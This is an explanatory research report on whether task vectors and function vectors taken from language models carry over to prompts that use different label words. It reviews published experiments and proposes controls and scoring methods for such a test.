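# Whether task vectors and function vectors work across different label vocabularies

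## What are task vectors and function vectors, and what is a label vocabulary?

Task vectors and function vectors are lists of numbers that researchers copy from a language model while it processes a prompt with worked examples of a task. When they insert such a vector into a second run of the model, whose prompt has no examples, the model often still does the task. In the original tests, the answers came from the same set of words in both runs. This report covers whether the vectors still work when the answers must come from a different set, because that would help show what the vectors contain.

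A prompt might list a few short film reviews, each labelled "positive" or "negative", and end with a review that the model has to label. If every "positive" is replaced with "cat" and every "negative" with "dog", the judgement about each film stays the same, but the meaning of the new labels gives no hint of which one goes with a good film. Tao, Chen and Liu (2024), in *Inference and Verbalization Functions During In-Context Learning*, hypothesised that models handle irrelevant labels like these in two steps. An inference function solves the task, and a verbalization function then maps the inferred answer onto the label words. If so, a vector taken from the positive/negative prompt and used in the cat/dog prompt could in principle carry over only the first step, and the model would still answer "cat" or "dog". It could also carry over both steps together, and the model would then answer "positive"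 or "negative", even though the prompt uses neither label.

### The parts of the model that matter

In-context learning is a language model's ability to do a new task from a few worked examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. The worked examples are called demonstrations, and the final input, which the model must answer, is called the query. The model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a list of numbers, which its layers update one after another. A token's list after a given layer is its hidden state at that layer. GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, has 28 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers. The papers that introduced task vectors and function vectors both used it.

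Inside each layer, attention heads move information from one token position to another. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) compares the stream of hidden states to an addressable memory that the heads read from and write to. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state at the final token into a probability for every possible next token. The demonstrations can therefore affect the answer only if attention heads carry information from them to that final position, and both methods look for the task there.

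*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes activation patching as overwriting some activations during one run with activations saved from an earlier run on a different input, then observing how the output changes. The earlier run is the donor run, and the run that receives the activations is the recipient run. The technique is also called interchange intervention, among other names. Patching tests whether activations affect the output, whereas inspecting them can reveal a pattern that correlates with a task even if the model doesn't use it.

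### The task vector: replacing a hidden state

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, asked whether a model compresses its demonstrations into one vector and then works from that vector alone. Write $S$ for the demonstrations, $x$ for the query and $T$ for the model. Their proposal is that

$$T([S,x]) = f(x;\,\mathcal{A}(S)).$$

The learning part $\mathcal{A}$ turns the demonstrations $S$ into a vector $\theta = \mathcal{A}(S)$ that does not depend on the query $x$. The rule application $f$ then uses $\theta$ to answer the query, with no further access to the demonstrations. Neither claim is obviously true of a transformer (the design behind these models), since its attention heads can attend to both $S$ and $x$ at every layer.

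Hendel and colleagues used prompts like "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →". They guessed that the first $L$ layers compute $\theta$ at the last arrow and the remaining layers apply it. To test this, they extracted $\theta$ from a prompt that ends with a dummy query, such as "Plum", because the early layers at the last arrow can attend to the query and $\theta$ might otherwise contain information about it. (They also tried blocking attention to the query, which worked poorly.) The later layers can attend to the demonstrations directly, so they put only the real query and an arrow in the recipient prompt and replaced the arrow's hidden state at layer $L$ with $\theta$. They chose $L$ by trying the layers in turn on a development set. Accuracy peaked at a similar middle layer in every model, whatever its size.

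"In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors" tested task vectors in seven models of 2.8 to 30 billion parameters, on 18 tasks with one-token answers, such as giving the next letter, translating a word from French, or naming a country's capital. With the vector in place of demonstrations, the models reached about 80–90% of their accuracy with ordinary in-context learning. With neither, their accuracy was only 10–20%.

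Scores on individual tasks vary a good deal from the averages. In LLaMA 13B, turning a verb into its "-ing" form scored 0.96 with either the vector or demonstrations, but naming the previous letter fell from 0.50 with demonstrations to 0.34 with the vector. In the smallest model, Pythia 2.8B, English-to-Spanish translation fell from 0.76 to 0.26. Picking the first item of a list barely tests the vector in LLaMA 30B, which scored 0.96 with neither demonstrations nor a vector.

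Hendel and colleagues also extracted 50 vectors per task from LLaMA 7B, using different demonstrations and dummy queries each time. Vectors of the same task lay closer together than vectors of different tasks, which is good evidence that a vector reflects more than the particular examples in its prompt. But each task kept its own kind of answer throughout, so the result doesn't show how much of the clustering comes from the task and how much from its answer words.

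### The function vector: adding the output of a few heads

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) made a similar observation in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*. They averaged the last token's hidden state over many prompts that demonstrate antonyms. When they added this average at layer 12 of GPT-J on a prompt with only a query, the model gave the right antonym 24.3% of the time. They then looked for a more effective vector in the attention heads.

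Their starting point is that a layer builds its hidden state by addition:

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + m_\ell + \sum_j a_{\ell j}.$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the hidden state at the last token after layer $\ell$, $a_{\ell j}$ is what head $j$ of that layer adds to it, and $m_\ell$ is the output of the layer's feed-forward network. Because each head's contribution is a separate term, experimenters can measure heads one by one.

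First they compute each head's mean output on a task $t$, over a set $P_t$ of 100 prompts with ten correct demonstrations each:

$$\bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j} = \frac{1}{|P_t|}\sum_{p \in P_t} a_{\ell j}(p).$$

Next they take prompts $\tilde p$ in which they have shuffled the answers among the demonstrations, so that inputs and answers no longer match and the model has little to learn from. They run the model on such a prompt, replace one head's output with its mean from the correct prompts, and record how much the probability of the right answer $y$ rises. This is the causal indirect effect:

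$$\mathrm{CIE}(a_{\ell j}\mid \tilde p) = f(\tilde p \mid a_{\ell j} := \bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j})[y] - f(\tilde p)[y].$$

In this formula $f(\tilde p)[y]$ is the probability the model gives to $y$ after prompt $\tilde p$. If the shuffled prompt leaves the right antonym at 0.10 and the replacement lifts it to 0.15, the effect is 0.05. Averaging over 25 shuffled prompts per task, and over all tasks $\mathcal{T}$, gives each head's average indirect effect:

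$$\mathrm{AIE}(a_{\ell j}) = \frac{1}{25\,|\mathcal{T}|}\sum_{t\in\mathcal{T}}\,\sum_{k=1}^{25}\mathrm{CIE}(a_{\ell j}\mid\tilde p_{t,k}).$$

Here $|\mathcal{T}|$ is the number of tasks and $\tilde p_{t,k}$ is the $k$-th shuffled prompt for task $t$. The strongest head in GPT-J scores only about 0.053, so no head does the job alone. Todd and colleagues kept the ten highest-scoring heads of GPT-J's 448 as the set $\mathcal{A}$ (a different use of the letter from Hendel's), and 100 heads for Llama 2 70B, which has 5,120. The function vector of a task is the sum of the mean outputs of these heads on that task:

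$$v_t = \sum_{a_{\ell j}\in\mathcal{A}} \bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j}.$$

The set of heads is the same for every task in a given model, and only the averages differ between tasks. To use the vector, the experimenters add it to the hidden state at the last token, $h'_\ell = h_\ell + v_t$, about a third of the way up the model (layer 9 in GPT-J).

The main results cover six tasks: antonyms, capitalising a word, country to capital, English to French, present to past tense, and singular to plural. On prompts with only a query, the vector raised GPT-J's average accuracy from 5.5% to 57.5% and Llama 2 70B's from 8.2% to 83.8%. On 34 further tasks, GPT-J reached 46.1% with the vector and Llama 2 70B reached 74.2%.

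These percentages count only queries that the model already answers correctly with ten demonstrations. The 57.5% therefore measures how much of GPT-J's existing ability the vector restores, so a model that is bad at a task could still score well. Todd and colleagues repeated the GPT-J test without this filter and found similar results, with slight drops on a few tasks.

An inserted vector could change a model's behaviour without resembling anything the model normally produces. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) instead tests the effect of disabling attention heads, by replacing their output with an average over many tasks. Across 12 models of up to 7 billion parameters, disabling function-vector heads reduced accuracy with ten demonstrations much more than disabling induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy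 what came after it. The gap grew with model size, and in the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, the two kinds mattered about equally.

### How the two vectors differ

A task vector replaces the whole hidden state at one position, while a function vector is added to that state and keeps what the recipient run had computed there. Replacement loses little useful information when the recipient prompt contains only a query and an arrow. If the prompt also had demonstrations with cat/dog labels, replacement would erase whatever the model had gathered about those labels at that position by that layer, though later layers could still retrieve it from the demonstrations.

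The two vectors are also built differently. Hendel's is the full state from a single prompt, while Todd's is an average over 100 prompts and keeps only a few heads. In Todd's paper, an averaged hidden state reached 9.5% on the six tasks, against 57.5% for the function vector. This comparison can't be used to rank the two methods, because Todd and colleagues added the averaged state at a fixed layer, whereas Hendel and colleagues replaced the state at the best layer they could find.

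Both papers date from 2023 and used models that are now old, so their numbers are best read as the starting point for methods that are still in use, in many variants. ("Task vector" also has an older meaning, still current, of a direction in a model's weights, which is unrelated to labels.) *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2026) notes that existing methods vary widely in where and how they extract the vector. For example, in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) take a separate function vector from each prompt instead of an average, mostly in Gemma-2-2B, and report accuracy at the best layer and strength. They found that a prompt's vector is close to a weighted sum of the vectors from its individual demonstrations, with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925 (1 would mean the same direction).

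Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, reached a related view of Hendel's vector. They conjecture that it acts like one extra demonstration, blended from the real ones. In the simplified transformer that they analyse mathematically, the vector has two halves,

$$z = \begin{bmatrix} X\beta \\ Y\beta \end{bmatrix},$$

where $X$ holds the inputs of the demonstrations, $Y$ their answers, and $\beta$ the blending weights. Such a vector can only support a very simple rule, the matrix $Y\beta(X\beta)^\top$, which has rank one. A rule of that kind can't send $x$ to $y$ and also $y$ back to $x$, unless the two are equal or exact opposites. Real models show the predicted weakness. With the task vector, Llama-7B scored 0.91 at turning small letters into capitals and 0.99 at the reverse, but when one task mixed both directions it got 0.55, against 1.00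 with the ten demonstrations in the prompt. The two-way translation tasks are weaker evidence, since there ordinary in-context learning dropped too.

The $Y\beta$ half is the one that matters for the question about labels. If real models worked like the simplified one, a vector from positive/negative prompts would be partly made of the words "positive" and "negative". Real models may work differently, because by the middle layers the hidden states over those words could already represent something more abstract, such as "this review was favourable".

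### Task, label vocabulary and label assignment

Task identity is the relation the model has to compute, regardless of which words express the result. In the opening example, it is whether a review is favourable. The label vocabulary is the set of words used as answers. The label assignment is which word stands for which class, and two words can be assigned to two classes in two ways. The output mapping is the step from an inferred answer to a word, which Tao and colleagues call verbalization. All four labellings below have the same task identity.

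| Labelling | Favourable review | Unfavourable review | Difference from the first row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default labels | positive | negative | none |
| Default labels, swapped | negative | positive | assignment only |
| Arbitrary labels | cat | dog | vocabulary |
| Arbitrary labels, reversed | dog | cat | vocabulary |

A model can guess which default label goes with which class because the labels' ordinary meanings fit the task. If the labels are arbitrary, the prompt or the vector has to supply this assignment, or the model will be right only half the time even if it judges every review correctly.

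The best-known accuracy figures come from tasks such as naming a country's capital, where changing the answer word from "Paris" to "dog" would change the task itself. Transfer between label vocabularies makes sense mainly for classification, where a small set of classes can be given any names. Todd and colleagues included some classification tasks, one of which used 1,167 short film reviews labeled "positive" or "negative". In GPT-J, the sentiment vector had little effect on prompts containing only a query, even with the original labels. If it also failed with the labels "cat" and "dog" in GPT-J, we couldn't attribute that failure to the new labels.

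## What would show that a task vector works with new labels?

The papers that introduced task vectors and function vectors tested whether the vectors work in prompts unlike the ones they came from. The researchers changed the prompt's layout, the demonstrations and the sentences around the query, but they never tested the same task with a different set of answer words.

### What earlier tests changed

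Todd and colleagues extracted function vectors from prompts that used "Q:" and "A:" and tested them in GPT-J on 20 other templates, such as "Input:" and "Output:". On prompts with only a query, the vectors raised average accuracy over their six main tasks from 6.2% to 40.0%, though it varied a lot (plus or minus 16.7 points). They also tested queries in ordinary sentences. After 'The word "x", means', GPT-J gave an antonym within five tokens 1.5% of the time without the antonym vector and 55.2% of the time with it. Even in a sentence that calls for a synonym, the vector raised the rate of antonyms from 2.4% to 52.7%.

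Accuracy was highest when the vectors were added to prompts with shuffled demonstrations. They raised GPT-J's accuracy from 39.1% to 90.8% and Llama 2 70B's from 52.3% to 96.5%, both well above the scores with only a query, probably because shuffled demonstrations still show the model what kind of word to answer with. But those words came from the vector's own vocabulary, so the test never paired a vector with a prompt that used a different one.

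Later studies also kept the same answer words. *Comparing Bottom-Up and Top-Down Steering Approaches on In-Context Learning Tasks* (Brumley, Kwon and colleagues, 2024) repeated some of the tests on Llama 2-Chat 7B. Function vectors lost accuracy in ordinary sentences but still did considerably better than the unmodified model. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) is the largest such study, with 12 tasks, six models and 4,032 pairs of templates. Its vectors are differences between the average hidden state with demonstrations and without them. In Llama-3.1-8B, the antonym vectors scored 0.738 on their own templates and 0.744 on others, while English-to-Spanish fell from 0.833 to 0.656. However, every template names its task (one is "The opposite of X is"), so the recipient prompt already specified the task.

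Hendel and colleagues gave a model demonstrations of one task and inserted the task vector of another task with the same kind of input, to test which task the model would do. When the demonstrations gave the next letter of the alphabet and the vector came from a task of capitalising letters, the model did the vector's task 77% of the time. It did so 78% of the time when the vector came from a task of giving the first item of a list and the demonstrations gave the last, and 95% of the time when the vector came from a task of giving "-ing" forms and the demonstrations gave the past tense. Without the vector, the model did the demonstrated task correctly in at least 92% of cases.

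So an inserted vector can override the answers demonstrated in the recipient prompt. This could make transfer to new labels harder. If we insert a positive/negative vector into a prompt whose examples are labeled "cat" and "dog", it may override those labels too, and the model will answer "positive".

### The information that the vector can't supply

We would learn nothing about a vector from the simplest transfer test. That test would insert a vector from positive/negative demonstrations into a prompt with only a film review and an arrow, then check whether the model answers "cat" or "dog". It would certainly fail, because neither run mentions cats or dogs.

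Suppose the recipient prompt does make clear that the answers are "cat" and "dog". The model still can't tell which of them stands for a favourable review. With $K$ labels there are $K!$ possible assignments, so picking out the right one takes $\log_2(K!)$ bits of information:

$$\log_2(2!) = 1, \qquad \log_2(4!) = \log_2 24 \approx 4.6.$$

A vector extracted from other labels can't contain these bits. Imagine a model that judges every review perfectly and then picks an assignment at random. With two labels it gets everything right or everything wrong, which averages 50%. With four labels, one of the 24 assignments gets all four classes right, six get two right, eight get one right, and nine get none. If the classes are equally common, average accuracy is

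$$\frac{1\times 100\% + 6\times 50\% + 8\times 25\% + 9\times 0\%}{24} = 25\%.$$

With $K$ classes, the average is $1/K$, because each class has a one in $K$ chance of receiving its own label. A model that ignores the reviews and guesses would get the same score, so the task can transfer perfectly even when accuracy is at chance.

*In-Context Collapse in Vision-Language Models and How to Mitigate it* (2026) applies the same reasoning to image classification. It replaces the natural class names with arbitrary tokens such as "blorp", so the expected accuracy with no demonstrations is one divided by the number of classes. Any accuracy above that has to come from the mapping shown in the prompt.

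Labels with a fitting meaning would avoid the problem, because a model could work out for itself which label goes with which class. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (Yang, Cho and Inoue, 2025) points out that replacing positive/negative with favourable/unfavourable leaves the task the same, although attention heads that promote the old words may not promote the new ones. But a test with such labels would be easier to pass for the wrong reason, since a vector that merely pushes towards "positive" might also push towards words that mean nearly the same.

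### Three ways to supply it

Ordinary demonstrations with cat/dog labels would show the model which words to use and which class each word stands for. They would also teach it the task, so the vector would have nothing to add. The recipient prompt has to reveal less than that, but each way of limiting it still reveals some information that could help the model do the task without the vector.

One option is to use shuffled demonstrations in the new labels, such as real film reviews labelled "cat" or "dog" regardless of sentiment. These show the model the label vocabulary, the layout and the kind of input. Random shuffling can also suggest an assignment if it puts "cat" on more favourable reviews than unfavourable ones, so it is safer to balance the labels. With eight demonstrations, four of each class, "cat" would go on two favourable reviews and two unfavourable ones. Neither assignment is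 then right, and the test is whether the model separates favourable from unfavourable reviews, whichever label it gives to each.

A key stated in the prompt, such as "write cat for positive and dog for negative", gives the model the new words and the label each one replaces. Because the key also names the old labels, a model given "positive" and "negative" above a film review can probably infer the task without any vector. Tao and colleagues raise a similar worry about their own experiments, in which they move the state of a single query and the recipient run may solve the task without using it. We therefore need to know how well the model does on the same prompt, including the key, without the vector. The model could also produce the old label internally and then use the key to translate it, in which case correct answers wouldn't show that the vector represents the task apart from its labels.

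The third option is to demonstrate a different task in the new labels, such as labelling even numbers "cat" and odd ones "dog". These demonstrations introduce the words but contain nothing about films. They also leave open which word a favourable review should get, so the answers again need scoring for consistency. For a donor task with true/false answers, such as whether one sentence follows from another, the demonstrated task can supply the assignment as well. The prompt could label correct sums "cat" and incorrect sums "dog", and the model could carry over "cat" as the word for true. This reveals that the answers are about truth but doesn't fully describe the task. The disadvantage of the third option is that the model has to drop the demonstrated task while keeping its labels. Hendel's results suggest that a vector can make a model drop the task, but they give no reason to expect the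 model to keep the labels.

### How to score the answers

Suppose we use a stated key and 100 film reviews, half of them favourable. The model answers 60 with "positive" or "negative" and 40 with "cat" or "dog", and 36 of those 40 are correct. Raw accuracy is 36%, which is below the 50% expected from choosing "cat" or "dog" at random. Accuracy within the new labels is 90%. Someone who reported only the raw accuracy would conclude that transfer failed, but the 90% alone would hide that the model mostly ignored the key.

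The 60 answers in old labels should be scored too. If 54 of them are correct about the review, the model judged 90 of the 100 reviews correctly and mainly failed to switch vocabulary. If only 30 are correct, the vector seems to have pushed the model towards the old words without making it judge the reviews. Scoring only the 40 answers in new labels would also create a selection problem, since those reviews may have been the easy ones.

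To avoid the selection, an experimenter can compare the probabilities of "cat" and "dog" on all 100 reviews, ignoring all other words. *Unifying Attention Heads and Task Vectors via Hidden State Geometry* (Yang, Cho and colleagues, 2025) shows why both measures are needed. For a model to classify as accurately as its hidden states allow, the label words must be more probable than all other tokens, and the direction that separates the classes must line up with the difference between the label words. Comparing "cat" with "dog" tests only the second condition. The same paper found that demonstrations improved classification mostly by improving this alignment, while the hidden states separated the classes almost as well without demonstrations. If so, much of what demonstrations contribute to classification is the link to particular words, and a vector without a link to the new words might add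 little.

Consistently reversed answers carry information as well. If the model gets 4 of the 40 right instead of 36, it has still separated the reviews by class, and swapping "cat" and "dog" would make it 90% accurate. For two equally common classes, with errors equally likely in both, the information that an answer gives about the class is

$$I = 1 + p\log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p) \text{ bits},$$

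where $p$ is the accuracy. This comes to about 0.53 bits for both 90% and 10%, and to zero for 50%. When the prompt states a key, a reversal means that the model did the task and got the assignment backwards. With balanced shuffled demonstrations no assignment is correct, so either direction counts as success.

Picking whichever label assignment scores better inflates accuracy. If the model guesses on 40 reviews, the better of the two assignments will average about 56%. One remedy is to choose the assignment on half of the reviews and score it on the rest. Many queries also share the same demonstrations, and the model might settle on one assignment with one set of demonstrations and the opposite with another. Pooling the two would bring accuracy back to 50%.

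A small set of labels makes lucky answers likely in other ways too. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) notes that with five demonstrations and four possible labels, a model can get some answers right just by repeating labels from the prompt. The paper therefore adds a second evaluation in which the correct answer doesn't appear among the demonstrations. This doesn't work for arbitrary labels, because the demonstrations may be the only place where the model can find the word. Tests with arbitrary labels have to check for lucky answers by comparing the vector with other vectors instead.

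### Which comparisons are needed

Before testing a vector on new labels, we have to check that it works with the old ones. Todd's sentiment vector in GPT-J would fail this check, and whole model families can fail it too. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) used function vectors successfully on Qwen3 models but couldn't get them to induce tasks in Gemma 3 from a query alone. Nadaf requires an average accuracy above 0.10 on the vector's own templates, which is the right kind of check, though the threshold is low. In all six of Nadaf's models, how well a vector worked on its own template strongly predicted how well it worked on others (correlations of 0.80 to 0.93), so most failures to transfer came from vectors that were weak to begin with.

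A vector extracted from correct cat/dog demonstrations shows how well a vector can perform in the same recipient prompt. If this vector also fails, the problem lies in the prompt or the method, and the positive/negative vector's failure is little evidence that task vectors don't work with new labels. If it succeeds, the difference in performance between the two vectors shows how much is lost by changing labels. Both vectors need to come from enough demonstrations. *Label Words as Local Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2024) found that, on a knowledge-recall task, vectors performed as well as real demonstrations when they were extracted from at least three demonstrations.

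A random vector of equal length shows how any disturbance of that size affects the answers, but it is an easy control to beat. A stricter control is a vector from another task that uses the old labels, such as answering "positive" or "negative" to whether a restaurant order arrived on time. If that vector helps with film reviews as much as the sentiment vector does, the benefit comes from the shared labels or format rather than the task.

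The result can also depend on the layer where the vector is added. Function vectors work best in the early or middle layers, and their effect drops to nearly nothing in the late ones. The best layer for the old labels may not be the best for the new ones, so a test at a single layer could miss a real effect. But reporting the highest score across all layers tends to overstate the effect, because some layers may score well by chance. The experimenter should choose the layer on one set of queries, score it on another, and run the same search for the control vectors.

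Finally, measuring the angle between vectors extracted from two label vocabularies isn't enough to show that a task vector works with new labels. Nadaf found that once the task was known, the similarity of two vectors explained at most 1.1 percentage points more of the variation in transfer. Thousands of pairs transferred poorly even though they were closely aligned.

The choice of label words can also bias the result. "Dog" is slang for a bad film, so a model might lean towards it for unfavourable reviews even without a vector. Running both assignments and averaging the scores cancels this bias. So does using several pairs of words, as Tao and colleagues did with foo/bar and black/white.

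### What different results would mean

The table gives the results to expect if the vector comes from positive/negative demonstrations and works well with those labels. These results are inferences from what each kind of vector would contain, and a real vector could be a mixture of kinds.

| What the vector contains | Prompt with only a query | Prompt with a stated key | Balanced shuffled cat/dog demonstrations |
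|---|---|---|---|
| The task without label words | A judgement in unpredictable words | Correct new labels | New labels that separate the classes, in either direction |
| The old label words without the task | Old labels, no more accurate than with another task's vector | Old labels, or new labels no more accurate than without the vector | Old labels, or new labels that don't separate the classes |
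| The task and the old label words together | Correct old labels | Correct old labels, or correct new labels by translation | Correct old labels |
| The equivalent of one extra demonstration | Correct old labels on easy tasks | A mix of old and new labels | Mostly new labels that barely separate the classes |

The last row applies the conjecture by Dong and colleagues. One positive/negative demonstration among eight with cat/dog labels would probably have little influence.

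The original papers relied on prompts with only a query, which can't distinguish a vector that stores the task and its labels together from one that acts like an extra demonstration. If the prompt also includes a key explaining the new labels, correct answers in those labels could mean that the vector contains the task alone, or that the model found the old label and translated it.

A second donor prompt could distinguish these two possibilities. Its demonstrations would swap the default labels, with "negative" on favourable reviews and "positive" on unfavourable ones. We would extract a vector from it and insert it into the same recipient, with the same key. The answers "cat" and "dog" should swap if the model works by translating old labels, and stay the same if the vector contains only the judgement of the review. This test works only if the model can follow the swapped demonstrations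 in an ordinary prompt. If it keeps calling good reviews "positive", both donor prompts would give nearly the same vector.

### The closest published experiment

As of October 2026, no published experiment appears to test whether an averaged task vector or function vector extracted with one set of class labels works with arbitrary new ones. The closest is *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer* (Shan, 2026), which tests whether an operation transfers between numbers and letters. The study is by a single independent researcher and covers one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

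Shan used the integers 0 to 15, the letters a to p, and the four-digit binary strings. Each prompt asked for the next item, the previous item, or the item at the mirrored position in the list. For the number 3, Shan took the hidden state when the prompt asked for the previous item and subtracted the hidden state when it asked for the next one. Shan then added this difference to a run that asked for the letter after "i", to test whether the model's answer would move from "j" towards "h". Because 3 and "i" hold different positions in their lists, carrying over an answer from the number prompts wouldn't produce "h".

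The score is the share of the gap that the intervention closes. A score of 0 means no change, and 1 means that the model favours "h" over "j" as strongly as if the prompt had asked for the previous letter. Averaged over all 16 positions and both directions between numbers and letters, the score was 0.55. Random vectors of equal length scored about 0.03. As a stricter control, Shan added the difference for a wrong change of operation, which scored about 0.29, roughly half as much as the right one. Because there are only three operations, any wrong change shares at least one operation with the right one, which may explain some of the 0.29. The right difference scored 0.37 higher than this control in one direction, but only 0.16 higher in the other.

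This was the only one of 36 planned combinations of wording, symbol sets and operations to pass in both halves of the study. One in 36 overstates the failure rate, because the model was too inaccurate on most of the combinations for Shan to test them. Only 12 qualified in the first half and 6 in the second. Shan fixed the criteria before seeing the second half and corrected for all 36 combinations, which makes a lucky result unlikely (an adjusted p-value of 0.007). A rerun with different software gave the same numbers, but it mainly checks the code because it used the same model and data.

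Shan's result is modest evidence that part of an operation's representation can work with another set of symbols, but success was easier than it would be in a test of task vectors. Shan computed a separate difference for each input, whereas a single task vector has to work for every query. The recipient prompt also specified the form of the answer, and the model could use the familiar order of the letters to match them to numbers, which it couldn't do with labels like "cat" and "dog".

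## Does a task vector contain the words of the answers it was extracted with?

A vector extracted from positive/negative demonstrations would be hard to use with the labels "cat" and "dog" if it mainly made the model more likely to output the words "positive" and "negative". One way to check this is to convert the vector into words.

### Reading a vector as a list of words

A model turns its last hidden state into next-token probabilities in two steps. It rescales the state to a standard size, then compares it with a stored direction for each token in its vocabulary. Researchers can apply the same steps to a hidden state from an earlier layer, or to a vector they have computed, and they call this the logit lens. For a vector $v$ it gives

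$$D(v) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(v)\big),$$

where $\mathrm{LayerNorm}$ does the rescaling, $W_U$ holds the stored directions, and the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The tokens with the highest probabilities are the ones the vector would produce if it were the model's last hidden state. Since task vectors come from earlier layers, this is only a rough reading.

Todd and colleagues decoded their function vectors this way, and most decoded to the right kind of answer. The country-to-capital vector gave "Moscow", "Bangkok" and "Paris", and the singular-to-plural vector gave "cards", "stocks" and "helmets". The antonym vector gave words that suggest opposition, such as "negate" and "counterpart". The English-to-French vector gave mostly nonsense tokens.

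Answer words probably show up because the heads that make up a function vector attend most strongly to the answers in the demonstrations. Averaging over 100 prompts should blur the names of many different capitals but preserve two labels that recur in every prompt. This fits the sentiment vector, whose top four tokens are "positive" and "negative", each with and without a leading space, and whose fifth is "neutral". Since "neutral" was never a label in the data, the vector seems to point towards words for rating sentiment in general as well as the two labels.

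However, this is the same sentiment vector that had little effect on GPT-J. The vector for matching athletes to sports also had little effect, although it decoded to "basketball", "football" and "soccer". A vector can therefore contain the right words and still fail to make the model do the task. Todd and colleagues list no decodings for their other two classification datasets, which cover news topics and multiple-choice questions.

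Hendel and colleagues decoded task vectors into words and found some that describe the task as well as answers to it. In LLaMA 13B, the country-to-capital vector decoded to "Paris" and "Madrid" but also to "capital" and "cities". The French-to-English vector decoded to "English" and "translate", and the previous-letter vector to "alphabet" and "preceding". None of these descriptive words had appeared in the prompts. But the lists also contained unrelated words such as "Mason" and "Stuart", and someone picking apt words by eye from a list of 20 could find some by chance.

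The decodings also depended heavily on the model. In GPT-J, the country-to-capital vector gave mostly place names, much like Todd's, and the vector for "-ing" forms gave "getting", "storing" and "working". In Pythia 12B, nearly every vector decoded to single letters and common words such as "the" and "in". Yet Pythia's vectors worked about as well as GPT-J's on many tasks, so we can't infer much about how well a vector works from how readable its decoding is.

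### Are the words enough?

Todd and colleagues tested whether the decoded words account for what a function vector does. They took the decoded distribution $Q_t = D(v_t)$ for a task $t$, kept only the $k$ most probable tokens, and rescaled their probabilities to add up to 1. They then searched for a new vector that decodes to this shortened distribution:

$$\hat v_{t,k} = \arg\min_v\; \mathrm{CE}\big(Q_{t,k},\, D(v)\big), \qquad \mathrm{CE}(Q,P) = -\sum_w Q(w)\log P(w).$$

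The cross-entropy $\mathrm{CE}$ is smallest when the two distributions are identical. With $k = 100$ the match was nearly perfect for all six tasks, so the new vectors promote the same top words in the same proportions as the originals. The last step was to use the new vectors as function vectors on prompts with only a query.

| Task | Original vector | Rebuilt from top 100 tokens | Rebuilt from all tokens |
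|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 83.2% | 58.1% | 29.0% |
| Capitalise a word | 70.5% | 5.7% | 51.5% |
| Antonym | 48.2% | 4.8% | 39.6% |
| Singular to plural | 47.0% | 23.3% | 27.4% |
| English to French | 44.7% | 4.8% | 42.0% |
| Present to past | 19.7% | 4.4% | 6.8% |

The vector rebuilt from 100 tokens barely worked on four of the six tasks. It did best on capitals, probably because a general push towards capital cities is enough when the prompt contains "France" and the model already associates France with Paris.

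The last column is only weak evidence that the words are enough if we include all of them. A hidden state in GPT-J has 4,096 numbers, while decoding produces about 50,000 probabilities. A vector that matches all of those probabilities has to be close to a copy of the original, apart from its length and average value, which the rescaling removes. It's therefore unsurprising that the antonym vector recovered most of its accuracy. The lower score for capitals is harder to explain, though results varied by 15 to 19 points between runs.

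Todd and colleagues also measured which words become more probable when they add the vector to a run. With the query "South Africa", the country-to-capital vector raised the log probability of "Pret", the start of "Pretoria", by 4.7. If the logarithms are natural, its probability increased by a factor of about 110. The log probabilities of the five cities that the vector itself decodes to rose by only 0.2 to 1.3, or a factor of 1.2 to 3.7 in probability. So the vector mostly promotes answers that suit the query, and later layers must select those answers.

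The vector also loses nearly all of its effect in the late layers, which wouldn't happen if it simply pushed the model towards certain words. And adding a fixed vector $v$ can't turn each word into its antonym. If $w + v = w'$ and $w' + v = w$, then $2v = 0$, so the two words would have to be the same.

These results show that function vectors often contain answer words, but that those words are rarely sufficient to make the vector work. The results don't show whether the words are necessary. An experimenter could test this by removing the part of the sentiment vector that lies along the directions for "positive" and "negative" and checking whether the model still judges reviews correctly. The French vector suggests that readable answer words aren't always needed, since it scored 44.7% with no recognisable French word among its top five tokens.

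None of the six rebuilt tasks was a classification task, and the label words could matter more in classification. The results of Yang, Cho and colleagues suggest that a model can already judge a review without demonstrations. If so, the vector might mainly have to make "positive" and "negative" more likely as answers. GPT-J's sentiment vector is some evidence against this, because it contained both words and still had little effect.

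### Vectors that work but can't be read

Nadaf decoded vectors from newer models, the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B-v0.3. The 12 tasks included antonyms, capitals, plurals and the colours of objects. On average, between 0.3% and 3.5% of a vector's top 50 tokens were a correct answer to any input of the task, depending on the model. Even vectors that worked more than 90% of the time decoded to fragments. For example, the past-tense vector in Llama gave "deo", "aber" and "aday".

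This seems to conflict with the past-tense vector in Todd's paper, which decoded to "received" and "changed". One reason could be that Nadaf's count is stricter, since a plural noun only counts if it is on the task's list of 90 answers. Another could be that Nadaf subtracts the average state without demonstrations. If a template such as "The past tense of walk is" already makes the model more likely to predict past-tense verbs, the subtraction removes some of that effect. A sentiment vector built this way might keep its label words, because the subtraction would remove less of them if the template doesn't mention "positive" or "negative".

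Nadaf also compared the vectors' effectiveness with how easily the right answer can be decoded from the model's hidden states. An answer counted as decodable if it was among the top ten tokens at some layer. The comparison covered 72 combinations of 12 tasks and six models, and the cutoff for success was 10% on both measures.

| | Vector works | Vector fails |
|---|---|---|
| Answer decodable | 58 | 3 |
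| Answer not decodable | 10 | 1 |

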